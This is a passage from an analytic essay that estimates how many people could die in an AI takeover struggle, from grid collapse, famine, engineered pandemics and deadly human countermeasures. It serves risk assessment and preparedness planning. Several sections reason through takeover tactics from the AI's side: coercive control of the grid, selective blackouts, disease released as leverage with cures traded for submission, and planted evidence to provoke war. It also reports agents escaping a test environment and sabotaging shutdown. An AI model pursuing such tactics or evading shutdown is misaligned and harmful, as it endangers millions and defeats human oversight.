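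These harvests would still be much larger than those after the biggest nuclear war in the previous section, which cut crop production by about 90%. Eating the animals' feed would help here too, and farmers could replace some of the missing fertiliser by planting more legumes. Moersdorf and colleagues suggest using the first year to build wagons and hand tools, set up communication without electricity, and learn from small farms still using traditional methods. They also mention extracting nutrients from leaves. They do not estimate how many lives these measures would save.

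Many of ALLFED's other proposals, such as growing protein on natural gas, would not work without industry. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines almost the opposite disaster, in which the United States loses all outdoor farming and all trade but keeps its infrastructure intact. The country could then use its power and factories to make food in other ways. A takeover war that damaged both the fields and the grid would remove each system's main backup.

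### Two weeks and one year

Suppose a region of 10 million people loses power for two weeks, while the rest of the country keeps it. At 10 deaths per million per day, close to the rates in Spain and Puerto Rico, about 1,400 people would die. In weather like the Texas freeze, about 2,800 would die.

If a continent of 350 million people lost power for a year, the same multiplication would give 1.3 million deaths, or about 0.4% of the population. That figure is almost certainly much too low.

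The daily rate comes from outages in which neighbouring regions could send food and generators by lorry. Even the Texas freeze strained this system, because cities across the state were in trouble at the same time. Darrell Pile, who helped to coordinate the emergency response around Houston, told BuzzFeed News that no help was coming from the rest of Texas, unlike after Hurricane Harvey. If an outage covered a continent, no region could rely on its neighbours for help.

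The death rate measured in a two-week blackout also includes no deaths from hunger, because food stocks have not yet run out. In the fourth month of a continental failure, hunger might kill more people in a day than the blackout killed in its first two weeks. Before then, the death rate could fall for a time, because the frailest people would already have died.

Repairs would also take longer. A blackout that leaves the equipment intact can end in hours, as in Spain. But Moersdorf and colleagues note that large power transformers are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to produce, a figure that assumes the factories have electricity.

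A better estimate for the continent starts with food. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it normally grows enough plant food for one and a half times its population if none is exported or fed to animals. With North America's losses in the farm study, the first harvest would provide 105% of what people need, and the second 78%. The estimate assumes, as the nuclear famine model does, that each person gets either enough food to survive or none. The table shows how many would get none, depending on how much of the harvest reaches people.

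| Share of the harvest that reaches people | Without food after the first harvest | Without food after the second harvest, in total |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | none | 77 million |
| 90% | 19 million | 104 million |
| 50% | 166 million | 214 million |

In the first year, the number of deaths depends far more on transport than on farming. Raising the share of food delivered from 50% to 90% through good organisation would save about 147 million people, even if farming did not improve. In the second year, the poor harvest would kill tens of millions even if all the food were delivered, unless farmers adapted or grain had been left over.

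People also have to survive until the first harvest, and world food reserves last about four to seven months. A failure in October, when silos in the Northern Hemisphere are full, would leave more time to prepare than one in May. The table also leaves out deaths from cold, dirty water and lack of medicine. It overstates hunger in one respect, because it assumes that some people get full rations and the rest get nothing, which seldom happens even when food is shared unequally.

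### Would 90% of Americans die?

The best-known estimate of deaths from a national grid collapse is that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year. It comes from a July 2008 hearing of the House Armed Services Committee, where Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, which he had read before publication. In the novel, a nuclear weapon explodes high above the United States, its electromagnetic pulse destroys the infrastructure, and 90% of the population is dead a year later. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic.

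His witness was William Graham, who chaired the commission Congress had set up to study such attacks. Graham thought the figure was in the correct range. He acknowledged that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure, and judged that about 30 million could probably survive in a basically rural economy. Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, later repeated the 90% figure to Congress, and many articles have since cited it as an official finding.

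The claim therefore rests on a novel and an expert's quick judgment, and no published calculation supports it. The comparison with a rural economy is also weak. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but that was not the most its land could feed. Settlers were still ploughing new land, and the population kept growing for decades before tractors were common.

The farm study gives another reason for doubt, because even a 60% fall in yields would leave four times as much food per person as a 90% fall. The United States also normally feeds much of its maize and soybeans to animals. In the illustration above, hunger would kill 90% of the people in the first year only if more than nine-tenths of the harvest never reached anyone.

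Defenders of the 90% figure could reply that this might happen, because most Americans live far from the grain, few know how to farm, and people who flee the cities could eat the seed and the draft animals. Epidemics and violence would add to the death toll. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport keeps working, which a pessimist would dispute. A 90% death rate is possible if almost everything fails together and stays broken, but it is a poor central estimate. Tens of millions of deaths would be easier to defend for a year-long national collapse, and more than 100 million would require food distribution to fail on a vast scale.

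### Who would cut the power?

An AI has a strong reason to prevent such a collapse, because it also runs on electricity. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to function worldwide, and treats them as targets for humans trying to contain it: data centres, networks, robots, factories, and the power stations and lines that supply them. Governments might switch off the power despite terrible harm to their own people, so a blackout during a takeover could well be a human decision.

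An AI would usually gain more by capturing the grid than by destroying it. If it controlled the software that balances supply and demand, it could keep its data centres running and decide which cities got power. A mayor who cooperated might get electricity for the city's hospitals. People would have a reason to protect the engineers and power lines, since they would need electricity too. This control could last for years with few deaths, although the AI could threaten to cut off power to millions of people.

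The AI could also use short, selective power cuts as a weapon. For example, it might black out a capital for two days while it disabled the government's communications. At the death rates of past blackouts, this might kill about 100 to 200 people in a city of 8 million in mild weather, and perhaps 300 in a severe freeze. The AI would need the blackout to end on time, because a longer one would kill more people and be harder to repair.

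But grids do not always fail where an attacker wants them to. In 2025 Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power at the same time. In Texas, the biggest reason power stations stopped was that natural gas equipment failed. An AI that cut the electricity to one region might also stop the pumps and compressors that supply its own power station with fuel. Backup generators would protect a data centre only until their fuel ran out. A cautious AI would therefore have reason to leave the grid alone unless it was losing.

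An AI would have less reason to keep the public grid running if it had its own power stations, fuel and repair robots. It could then shut down the grid and lose little, while armies would lose the factories that supply them and governments would lose control of their cities. Cutting the power might even be the easiest way to defeat humanity, because it would require no bombs or disease.

Power stations need operators, and Moersdorf and colleagues think a pandemic much deadlier than Covid-19 could keep so many of them at home that the grid would collapse. An AI that still depended on people might therefore cut off its own electricity by accident if it released a disease to weaken its opponents, unless it found a way to keep enough operators healthy and at work.

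## How many could die from a disease used to disable resistance?

In some of the takeover stories above, AIs use disease against humans, and a few of those diseases kill far more people than any real epidemic has. Some past pandemics killed well under 1% of humanity, while the worst killed perhaps half the people in some European regions. Whether an AI would release a disease, and whether this would help it win, is still a matter of judgment.

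### The arithmetic of an epidemic

The number of people a disease kills is the population times the share who catch it times the infection fatality rate (the share of infected people who die). If a third of the world's 8.3 billion people catch a disease and 3% of them die, it kills 83 million people. The table shows how the death toll changes with the share infected and the infection fatality rate.

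| Share of humanity infected | 0.5% of the infected die | 3% die | 10% die | 50% die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 million | 25 million | 83 million | 415 million |
| One third | 14 million | 83 million | 277 million | 1.4 billion |
| 80% | 33 million | 199 million | 664 million | 3.3 billion |

The two shares affect each other. If many people fall ill in the same month, hospitals run out of beds and oxygen, and some patients die who would otherwise have recovered. But people who fear a deadly disease stay at home and avoid strangers, so fewer of them catch it. The bottom right corner of the table therefore applies only if people cannot or will not keep apart. This might be true during a takeover, for example if a city lost its water supply and everyone had to queue at the same few tankers.

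An epidemic also kills people who never catch the disease, because people with heart attacks or difficult births cannot get care. If lost care raised the world's usual 61 million deaths a year by a fifth, about 12 million more people would die that year. WHO estimates that deaths in 2021, the worst year of the Covid-19 pandemic, were 17.9% above the expected number, including deaths from the virus itself.

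Absent workers could cause many more deaths. Suppose a disease infects half of a power company's staff over ten weeks, and each patient is away for two weeks. On average, a tenth of the staff are away sick, and more at the peak. Others stay at home out of fear or to nurse relatives. Most companies could probably keep the power on for a while despite these absences. If they could not, hunger might kill more people than the disease. A disease that infected half of humanity and killed 1% of those infected would cause about 42 million deaths. In the earlier illustration of a continent without power, 166 million people had no food after the first harvest if only half of that harvest reached the population.

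### Three pandemics

Covid-19 is the best-documented large pandemic, but its death toll is still an estimate. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) puts excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at 14.83 million, with a range of 13.23 to 16.58 million. Only 100 countries had complete monthly death counts. For most of the others, the team predicted deaths from information such as the share of Covid-19 tests that were positive. India had usable records for only 17 of its 36 states and territories, and the estimate of its excess deaths ranges from 3.31 to 6.45 million.

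The estimate also depends on the assumed normal death rate, as with excess deaths in war. The team's first estimate of excess deaths in Germany was 195,000, which fell to 122,000 when they stopped adjusting the German records for missing deaths and used a simpler trend. If WHO's later total of 22.1 million for 2020 to 2023 is proportionally as uncertain as the two-year figure, the true number is probably between 20 and 25 million. Most people had probably caught the virus by the end of 2023. Even if only half had, fewer than 0.6% of those infected died.

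The influenza pandemic of 1918 was much deadlier, and estimates of its death toll vary far more. Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020) collects estimates from 17.4 million to 100 million, or about 1% to 5.4% of the people then alive. According to *Environments, Behaviors, and Inequalities*, a review of the 1918 and Covid-19 pandemics in the United States, about 500 million people caught the disease, a third of the world's population. If so, between 3.5% and 20% of those infected died.

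The lowest estimate, from researchers at the Dutch health research institute Nivel, is based on death statistics from the time. Their paper, *The 1918 influenza pandemic resulted in less than 20 million global deaths* (2018), calls totals above 25 million unrealistic. Johnson and Mueller, in *Updating the accounts* (2002), estimated about 50 million. They thought the real toll might be twice that, because many places never registered deaths, lost the records or recorded the wrong cause.

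Estimates of Japan's death toll from the 1918 flu depend heavily on the records used. Those based on death registers range from 257,000 to 481,000, less than 1% of the population. *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra 2013) used population counts for each prefecture and found a loss of about 2 million people, or 3.6% to 3.7%. Some of that loss could be babies who were never conceived rather than people who died. But if registers elsewhere in Asia missed deaths on a similar scale, the lowest estimate of worldwide deaths is too low.

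The same influenza would probably kill a smaller share of people today. Our World in Data notes that most victims may have died not of the influenza itself but of the bacterial pneumonia that followed, which antibiotics can now treat. Many people were also undernourished, and the First World War had weakened whole populations. A long takeover war could remove much of this advantage by closing pharmacies and leaving people hungry. Aircraft could also spread the disease much faster than steamships did in 1918.

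The Black Death, a plague epidemic that reached Europe in 1347, killed a far larger share of the population. *Validation of Inverse Seasonal Peak Mortality in Medieval Plagues* says that 30% to 60% of Europeans died within four years, while some nineteenth-century historians put the share at 25% or more. Nobody knows what share of people caught the disease, so historians can estimate only the overall death toll. Many of the best records come from towns, but at least three-quarters of people in every European region lived in the countryside.

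Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, used old pollen to study rural deaths from the plague. Medieval farming needed a lot of labour, so a region that lost half its people should have grown much less grain. The team compared pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands in the centuries before and after the plague. In central Italy, farming shrank and forest grew back, while in Poland farming kept expanding. They concluded that the plague devastated some regions and had little or no effect on others. Pollen is evidence of farming rather than deaths, and farmers can switch from grain to livestock, but the results make it hard to defend the claim that half of all Europeans died.

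| Pandemic | Share of the population killed | Deaths if the same share of humanity died today |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, 2020–2023 | about 0.3% of the world | about 23 million |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | about 1% to 5.4% of the world | 79 to 450 million |
| Black Death, 1347–1351 | 25% to 60% of Europe | 2.1 to 5.0 billion |

The last row is the least reliable, because it assumes that the whole world would suffer as badly as medieval Europe. By the higher estimates, plague killed 50 million people in Europe, about an eighth of the roughly 400 million people then alive worldwide. It also killed many people in Asia and Africa, but the records there are too poor to give a world total.

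### How analysts have counted the deaths

In Scientific American, Michael Vermeer of RAND calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. His team still considered a pandemic a plausible way for an AI to cause extinction, unlike a nuclear war. The main obstacle would be that communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way.

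Vermeer's figure assumes that the disease reaches everyone. If 5% of humanity stayed isolated, about 415 million people would escape infection, and the number of survivors would be nearly the same whether the disease killed 99.9% or 99.99% of the rest. Isolation protected American Samoa during the 1918 influenza pandemic. It kept infected ships out and had no deaths from the disease, while influenza reportedly killed about a quarter of the people in Samoa, a short voyage away.

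Isolated communities matter less for the toll of a struggle. A village that nobody enters or leaves is no danger to an AI's data centres, so an AI fighting for control might have no reason to pursue its inhabitants. The RAND team also thought that an AI could cause extinction only if it intended to and could keep operating without human support. An AI could kill a tenth of humanity without meeting either condition, perhaps by misjudging how deadly a disease would be.

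Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimated the cost of two AI-caused pandemics in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They reviewed 130 works on advanced AI and its risks, and found 12 scenarios detailed enough to estimate costs for. In one of these, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote only that "a significant number of people could die" before a vaccine was ready. The Apollo team assumed a fatality rate near the low end of estimates for the Black Death. If 25% to 35% of 8 billion people died, the toll would be 2.0 to 2.8 billion.

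The team then valued each death at $50,000, for a total cost of $100 trillion to $140 trillion. The $50,000 comes from Richard Posner's 2004 book on catastrophes, which used it as the value of a statistical life, meaning the price of a small reduction in the risk of death, scaled up to one life. American government agencies use around $10 million. At that value, 2.4 billion deaths would cost about 50 times all the wealth in the world.

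The second scenario describes a pandemic "throwing the world into chaos", and the team gave it the economic cost of Covid-19, about $14.4 trillion. The Black Death comparison makes the first pandemic look about eight times as bad. If both pandemics were as deadly as their historical models, the first would kill about 100 times as many people. The monetary gap is smaller because the Covid-19 figure measures economic losses, while the Black Death figure counts only deaths. If "a significant number" meant 1% of humanity, the first pandemic would cost $4 trillion by the team's method. It would then look milder than the second, even though it would kill more than three times as many people as Covid-19 did.

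The Apollo team was comparing the severity of scenarios and did not estimate how likely they were, so its figure of 2 billion deaths is an assumption rather than a forecast. The *Playbook* classes a pandemic on this scale as "bounded" because it reserves its most severe category for outcomes as permanent as extinction.

### Could an AI use disease for a limited aim?

An AI that wanted only to stop governments and armies from acting might prefer a disease that made people too ill to work but from which nearly all recovered. Influenza had a similar effect in June 1918, when about half a million German soldiers caught it. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* attributes the failure of Germany's offensive on the Western Front to the outbreak. That is probably too simple, since the German army was also short of food and reserves, and Allied soldiers were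 catching the same disease.

In the spring of 1918, the influenza was about as mild as an ordinary seasonal outbreak. A much deadlier wave followed in the autumn, possibly because the virus had mutated. A disease that an AI expected to stay mild could also become deadlier. Suppose the AI plans for 0.1% of humanity to die, or 8.3 million people, but the disease has a 10% chance of becoming as deadly as the 1918 influenza was by the highest estimate. The expected toll is then about 52 million, more than six times what the AI planned.

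An AI would also struggle to limit a contagious disease to its opponents, because soldiers and officials have contact with their families and the public. Even in 1918, influenza reached remote settlements in Alaska. The Black Death spared some regions, but Izdebski and colleagues attribute this to differences in climate, ecology and ways of life, which an attacker could not easily control.

The disease might kill people the AI needed. In the 1918 flu pandemic, death rates among people aged 15 to 34 were 20 times higher than in earlier years, while many older people seem to have had some immunity from an outbreak around 1890. A similar disease today would kill many engineers and technicians, while the politicians the AI wanted to stop, many of them in their sixties, might be able to keep working.

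Governments can also survive a lot of illness. When Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, went into intensive care with Covid-19 in April 2020, the foreign secretary took over his duties and the government carried on. In Peru, Msemburi and colleagues estimate that deaths in 2020 and 2021 were almost double the expected number, but the country still had a government, an army and electricity. England and France lost a large share of their people to the Black Death but were fighting each other again by 1355.

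Medieval kingdoms depended less on specialists than modern countries do, so a toll like that of the Black Death might now destroy a country's government, power grid and food supply. If an AI still needed human workers, a disease severe enough to stop its opponents could also bring down the systems that kept it running, while one mild enough to spare the workers might leave its opponents able to fight.

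A treatment could help an AI avoid this problem. The AI could use it to protect the workers it needed and offer it to governments that stopped attacking the AI. The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story similarly gains power by designing cures. Humans might have no quick alternative. In a scenario by Bengio and colleagues, quoted by Stix and colleagues, a vaccine takes months or years even with help from friendly superintelligent AIs, because people still have to test and manufacture it.

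The AI would face some of the same delays, since its treatment would also need factories, lorries and nurses. Some patients might refuse medicine from the system that had made them ill. A government might also reject the deal because the AI could later release another disease and demand more.

Even if both sides kept a deal, a huge number of people could die. Suppose a disease infects half of humanity and, untreated, would kill 10% of those infected, or 415 million people. If the treatment prevents 90% of deaths among patients who get it in time, but only half of those infected do, about 228 million people still die. If everyone infected gets it in time, about 42 million die, nearly twice as many as in the Covid-19 pandemic.

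## How many could die from human attempts to stop the takeover?

A government that refused to bargain with an AI would have to fight it. The AI and the public would rely on many of the same power stations, cables and data centres, so both sides could cause deaths without meaning to.

An AI that cared more about people would generally kill fewer of them. A government, however, might accept millions of deaths because it cared about people and expected a takeover to kill many more, so kinder officials would not necessarily prevent those deaths. Better information might prevent them, since officials could have to act before they knew how strong the AI was, or whether it was attacking at all.

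### Countermeasures with global reach

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the survival of the US government. He examined three responses that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue AI. He concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

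The pulse would probably kill the most people. If it cut off power across a continent for a year, tens of millions could die. It might wreck the power supply and still leave many of the AI's computers working, and nobody can know in advance how much damage it would do. An AI with protected robots or backup copies might also recover sooner than the people who attacked it. Vermeer therefore thinks a pulse would make sense only if it reduced the AI's ability to threaten humans more than it reduced humans' ability to respond.

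Other countries might also retaliate, because the attack would look to them like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer warns that even partner nations might respond in kind. The United States could tell them what it was doing, but they might not believe the message, since an AI could be forging such messages. If they retaliated, the attempt to stop a takeover could cause a nuclear famine.

An internet shutdown would cause harm more gradually. Banks, emergency services, traffic control and much of the equipment that runs critical infrastructure depend on the internet. Vermeer expects massive economic harm and significant harm to human well-being, but does not estimate the number of deaths. About 167,000 people die worldwide on an ordinary day. If losing the internet raised that number by 5%, a month-long shutdown would kill about 250,000 people. The 5% is a guess, and the toll would be far higher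 if food deliveries stopped.

A shutdown would also be incomplete, and a capable AI might find ways to keep communicating. Even if it could not, people would still have to find and delete its copies without using the internet to organise the search. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI could hide dormant copies on household devices and restart when governments relaxed their restrictions. Officials who could not be sure the AI was gone might keep the network off for months, and people would go on dying from the shutdown after the AI had stopped doing harm.

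The AI tools would probably do the least damage. One kind would delete the rogue AI wherever it had spread, and another would compete with it for computing power. Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative. A tool under tight human control might be too weak to defeat an AI without such limits, while a tool with more freedom might itself go rogue. The kind that competes for computing power could also slow down computers that hospitals needed.

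Vermeer deliberately left out smaller measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. He thinks these would probably be better if officials knew where the AI was running. His pessimism therefore applies mainly to a crisis that has already spread worldwide. If governments had agreed on a plan beforehand, they might be able to coordinate many local shutdowns and avoid a global one.

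### Blaming the wrong enemy

Officials might not know at first that they were fighting an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency that explored this problem. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The 50 players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Seventeen players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

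The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

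During the first turn, the players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to respond forcefully enough to deter or prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help within days to secure networks and stop the AI from spreading. The United States could hardly ask for that help while preparing to fight China.

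The players were bound to ask who had attacked, because RAND had withheld the answer. A two-hour game is also weak evidence of what a real government would do. But the responses would conflict in a real crisis too, and that conflict shows how a mistake could start a war.

Suppose an AI attacks both the United States and Chinese cities. American officials blame China for the attack on their country and send warships towards Taiwan. China's leaders know they did not attack the United States, so they suspect the Americans of using the crisis as an excuse for war. They put their missiles on alert, and American officials take this as proof that China was responsible. Neither government is looking for the AI, and each now has a reason to strike first.

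Even a small chance of such a war could add more expected deaths than the original attack caused. If there is a 30% chance that officials blame the wrong country, and a 2% chance that this mistake leads to a nuclear war that kills 360 million people directly, the expected toll is about 2.2 million. That is more than 80,000 times the 26 deaths in Los Angeles. Wrongly blaming a rogue AI would also be dangerous. If China had carried out the attack, officials who made that mistake might give China details of their own defences.

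An AI trying to turn humans against each other, like the AIs in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, might encourage these mistakes. Planting evidence against a foreign government would take far fewer resources than building an army.

Fear of further attacks could make officials more willing to take risks. Smith and colleagues report that uncertainty about what might come next pushed players towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures that would cause disruption. The players did not know which systems they most needed to unplug, or how unplugging them would affect the public. When they learned that an AI was responsible, all four groups looked for ways to attack it, and their ideas went as far as electromagnetic pulse weapons.

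Civilians might also join in. Some players thought the public might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Players found it easier to agree on steps that would help no matter who was behind the attack, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also wanted to set up a private line to the Chinese government before any crisis. The line would be most useful in the first few days, when each government might suspect the other.

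### How much harm to accept

Gruetzemacher divides incidents into three classes by how severe a response they call for. In Class 0, the response affects no more than a single data centre. In Class 1, authorities restrict data centres, networks or robots on a larger scale. In Class 2, they shut down power and other critical infrastructure across wide areas and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an existential outcome.

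A Class 2 response would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Most of them might survive, since those affected would include people who only lose tap water for two days. But if it affected 4 billion people and killed 1% of them, 40 million would die.

Gruetzemacher would therefore reserve Class 2 measures for a moment when humanity was about to lose control. The highest political leaders would have to approve them and be extremely confident that the threat was real. He admits that leaders may not be able to become that confident quickly. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so leaders would also have little guidance.

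Gruetzemacher suggests that authorities use a class of measures once an incident has done roughly as much damage as the measures themselves would do. This seems reasonable for an accident, such as AI systems overloading the grid as they compete for electricity, because the damage so far gives some idea of the danger. The rule would work badly against an AI like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, which does little visible harm until it has won. Officials would have to act against such an AI based on the harm they expected it to do.

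For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, similar to the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. He thinks they are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much harm. But he suggests that operators may need instructions to shut down infrastructure by default if they cannot reach the people in charge. An ordinary communications failure could then cut off power to millions of people.

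He also wants governments to prepare food, medicine and power supplies so that a shutdown would kill fewer people. Food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though Gruetzemacher says no country has acted on their findings. Leaders who thought the harm from a shutdown would be manageable would be more willing to order one. An AI might recognise this and decide a takeover was too risky.

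This deterrent could fail. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that an AI might take large risks if it knew its developers were about to replace it. But a reserve of grain and insulin would save lives in a long blackout no matter who caused it, so there is a case for preparing even if it doesn't deter an AI.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

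Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability. An incident would qualify if a system's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage. It would also qualify if the system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, even if nobody was hurt.

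Supporters of requiring a kill switch for AI argue that no law currently guarantees that companies can switch off their own systems. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) also objects that the government had to use an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models. An early shutdown at one company would probably kill very few people, and it might spare the government from having to consider a national shutdown.

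But people increasingly depend on these systems. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of keeping businesses running after a shutdown, and a hospital that used a model to check prescriptions could face the same problem. The bill requires officials who write the rules to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version. The part on emergency orders requires only that an order be proportionate to the incident.

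A company could challenge an order within 48 hours, and the department would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week, or longer if the company had to go to court.

The bill may also be too narrow to stop a takeover. It excludes incidents during structured testing, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the July breach began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released. A company's switch also cannot stop copies of its model on computers that other people control. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them.

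In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, newly elected to House Democrats' fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. In the Senate, Republican Rand Paul blocked John Kennedy's attempt to pass a kill switch bill quickly, as Mark (2026) reports in *AI kill switch bill is dead*. Democrats will control both chambers in 2027, but President Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, according to Giella (2026) in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.

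### When would a deadly shutdown be justified?

Switching off one company's model is a much easier decision than switching off a continent's power. Suppose officials want to keep the expected number of deaths as low as possible. Let *N* be the number of people a shutdown would kill and *D* the number a takeover would kill. Let *q* be the chance that a takeover attempt is really under way, and *r* the amount by which the shutdown would reduce the AI's chance of success if it is. The shutdown saves lives on average if

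*N* < *q* × *r* × *D*.

*D* includes people who would die after the AI won, because preventing the takeover would save them too. The formula counts only deaths, so a government that also valued keeping humans in control would accept a somewhat deadlier shutdown than the formula implies.

Suppose a takeover would kill 1 billion people, and a shutdown would cut the AI's chance of success from 50% to 20%, so *r* is 0.3. If officials are certain that the AI is attacking, the shutdown saves lives on average as long as it kills fewer than 300 million people.

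They would rarely be certain that a takeover attempt was real. Suppose an AI attempts a takeover in one year out of 100, and a warning system detects 90% of attempts but gives a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Over 10,000 years, the system would give 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. Only about 15% of alarms would be real, so the largest acceptable death toll would fall from 300 million to about 46 million.

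The table shows how much a shutdown would have to reduce the AI's chance of success to justify the deaths it would cause. The death tolls are invented.

| Shutdown | Deaths | Reduction needed if the attack is certain | Reduction needed if 15% of alarms are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group of data centres | 100 | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 1.5 million |
| One country's networks for two weeks | 50,000 | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 3,000 |
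| A continent's power for a year | 100 million | 10 percentage points | about 65 percentage points |
| The whole world's power for a year | 1 billion | 100 percentage points | impossible |

False alarms hardly matter if a shutdown kills very few people. If *r* is 0.3 and each shutdown killed 100 people, one real attack would justify about 3 million false alarms. If each shutdown killed 100 million, at least one alarm in three would have to be real to justify the shutdowns.

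Real events could easily cause false alarms. In November 2026, outages disrupted email, air travel and banking within days of each other. Giella reports that the Trump administration insists the outages were not linked, but a warning system that treated simultaneous failures as a sign of an AI attack might have gone off that week.

Officials could wait for better evidence, but the AI might use the time to spread. The case for waiting is stronger when the shutdown would kill more people. Suppose that after one day officials would know for certain whether the alarm was real, but a shutdown would then reduce the AI's chance of success by only 10 percentage points instead of 30. If the shutdown kills 20 million people, acting at once saves a net average of 26 million lives per alarm, and waiting saves 12 million. If it kills 40 million, acting at once saves about 6 million and waiting saves 9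 million.

Gruetzemacher's preparations would make it safer to act early. If stocks of food and medicine reduced the toll of a shutdown from 40 million to 4 million, a shutdown would be worth ordering when the chance of a real attack was 1.3%, instead of 13%. But officials might then order more shutdowns by mistake, and ten of them would kill 40 million people, as many as a single shutdown without the stocks.

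Some countermeasures could fail this test even if the attack were certain. If a pulse did more harm to governments than to the AI, it would raise the AI's chance of success and would not justify any deaths. The risk of retaliation also adds to the expected toll. For example, a 5% chance of provoking a nuclear war that kills 360 million people would add 18 million deaths.

The answer also depends on whose deaths a government counts. Suppose an American countermeasure would kill 1 million people at home and 60 million abroad, and 15% of alarms are real. Americans make up about 4% of humanity, so they would be about 40 million of the takeover's billion victims. The countermeasure would save about 1.8 million of them on average. A government that counted only its own citizens would go ahead, although worldwide the countermeasure would kill about 15 million more people than it saved.

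## How large do researchers expect the toll to be?

The few researchers who have published a figure mostly expect a takeover to kill more than a billion people, the number used as an example for the shutdown rule in the previous section. But they usually count everyone who dies because of the takeover, including people who die after the AI has won. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research are the most useful here because they give a separate figure for the struggle.

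### How Greenblatt reaches 50%

All of Greenblatt's figures assume that misaligned AIs have taken over. He first estimates the risk from their industrial expansion. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motivation to keep humans alive, either because they cared a little or because another civilisation offered them something in return. In roughly one in five of those cases, that motivation would not be enough, for example because rival AIs were racing each other and could not risk slowing down. This leaves about a 70% chance that a slight motivation protects people. The chance that people are protected rises a little because some AIs might care a great deal about humans, and others might not want to expand quickly. Greenblatt concludes that expansion has a 25% chance of killing a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction.

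He gives much less weight to AIs that want people dead. He writes that the struggle itself could kill most people or almost nobody, and guesses that it would kill 25% of people on average.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% |
| A wish to kill humans | 4% | no figure, but an 8% chance of many deaths |
| The struggle, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | about 25% |
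| All causes together | about 25% | about 50% |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or about a quarter. In the other 75% of takeovers, Greenblatt expects around 35% of people to die. That adds roughly another 25% of humanity to the average toll, bringing it to about half.

Greenblatt does not show how he got the 35%, but his other figures give roughly the same result. They imply that, in takeovers that do not end in extinction, expansion kills about 17% of people and the struggle about 21%. An AI's wish to kill people might account for another 3%. If these dangers are independent, the share who survive all three is 0.83 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 64%, so 36% die.

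Greenblatt's 25% applies only to the 85% of takeovers in which expansion does not cause extinction, so the struggle's part of the total is about 21% of humanity (85% of 25%), or some 1.7 billion of the people now alive. This leaves out anyone who dies in the struggle when expansion later kills everyone else. If the struggle also kills a quarter of humanity in those cases, its full toll is 25%, or about 2.1 billion people. It could be higher, since an AI that would later let everyone die would have little reason to spare people during the struggle.

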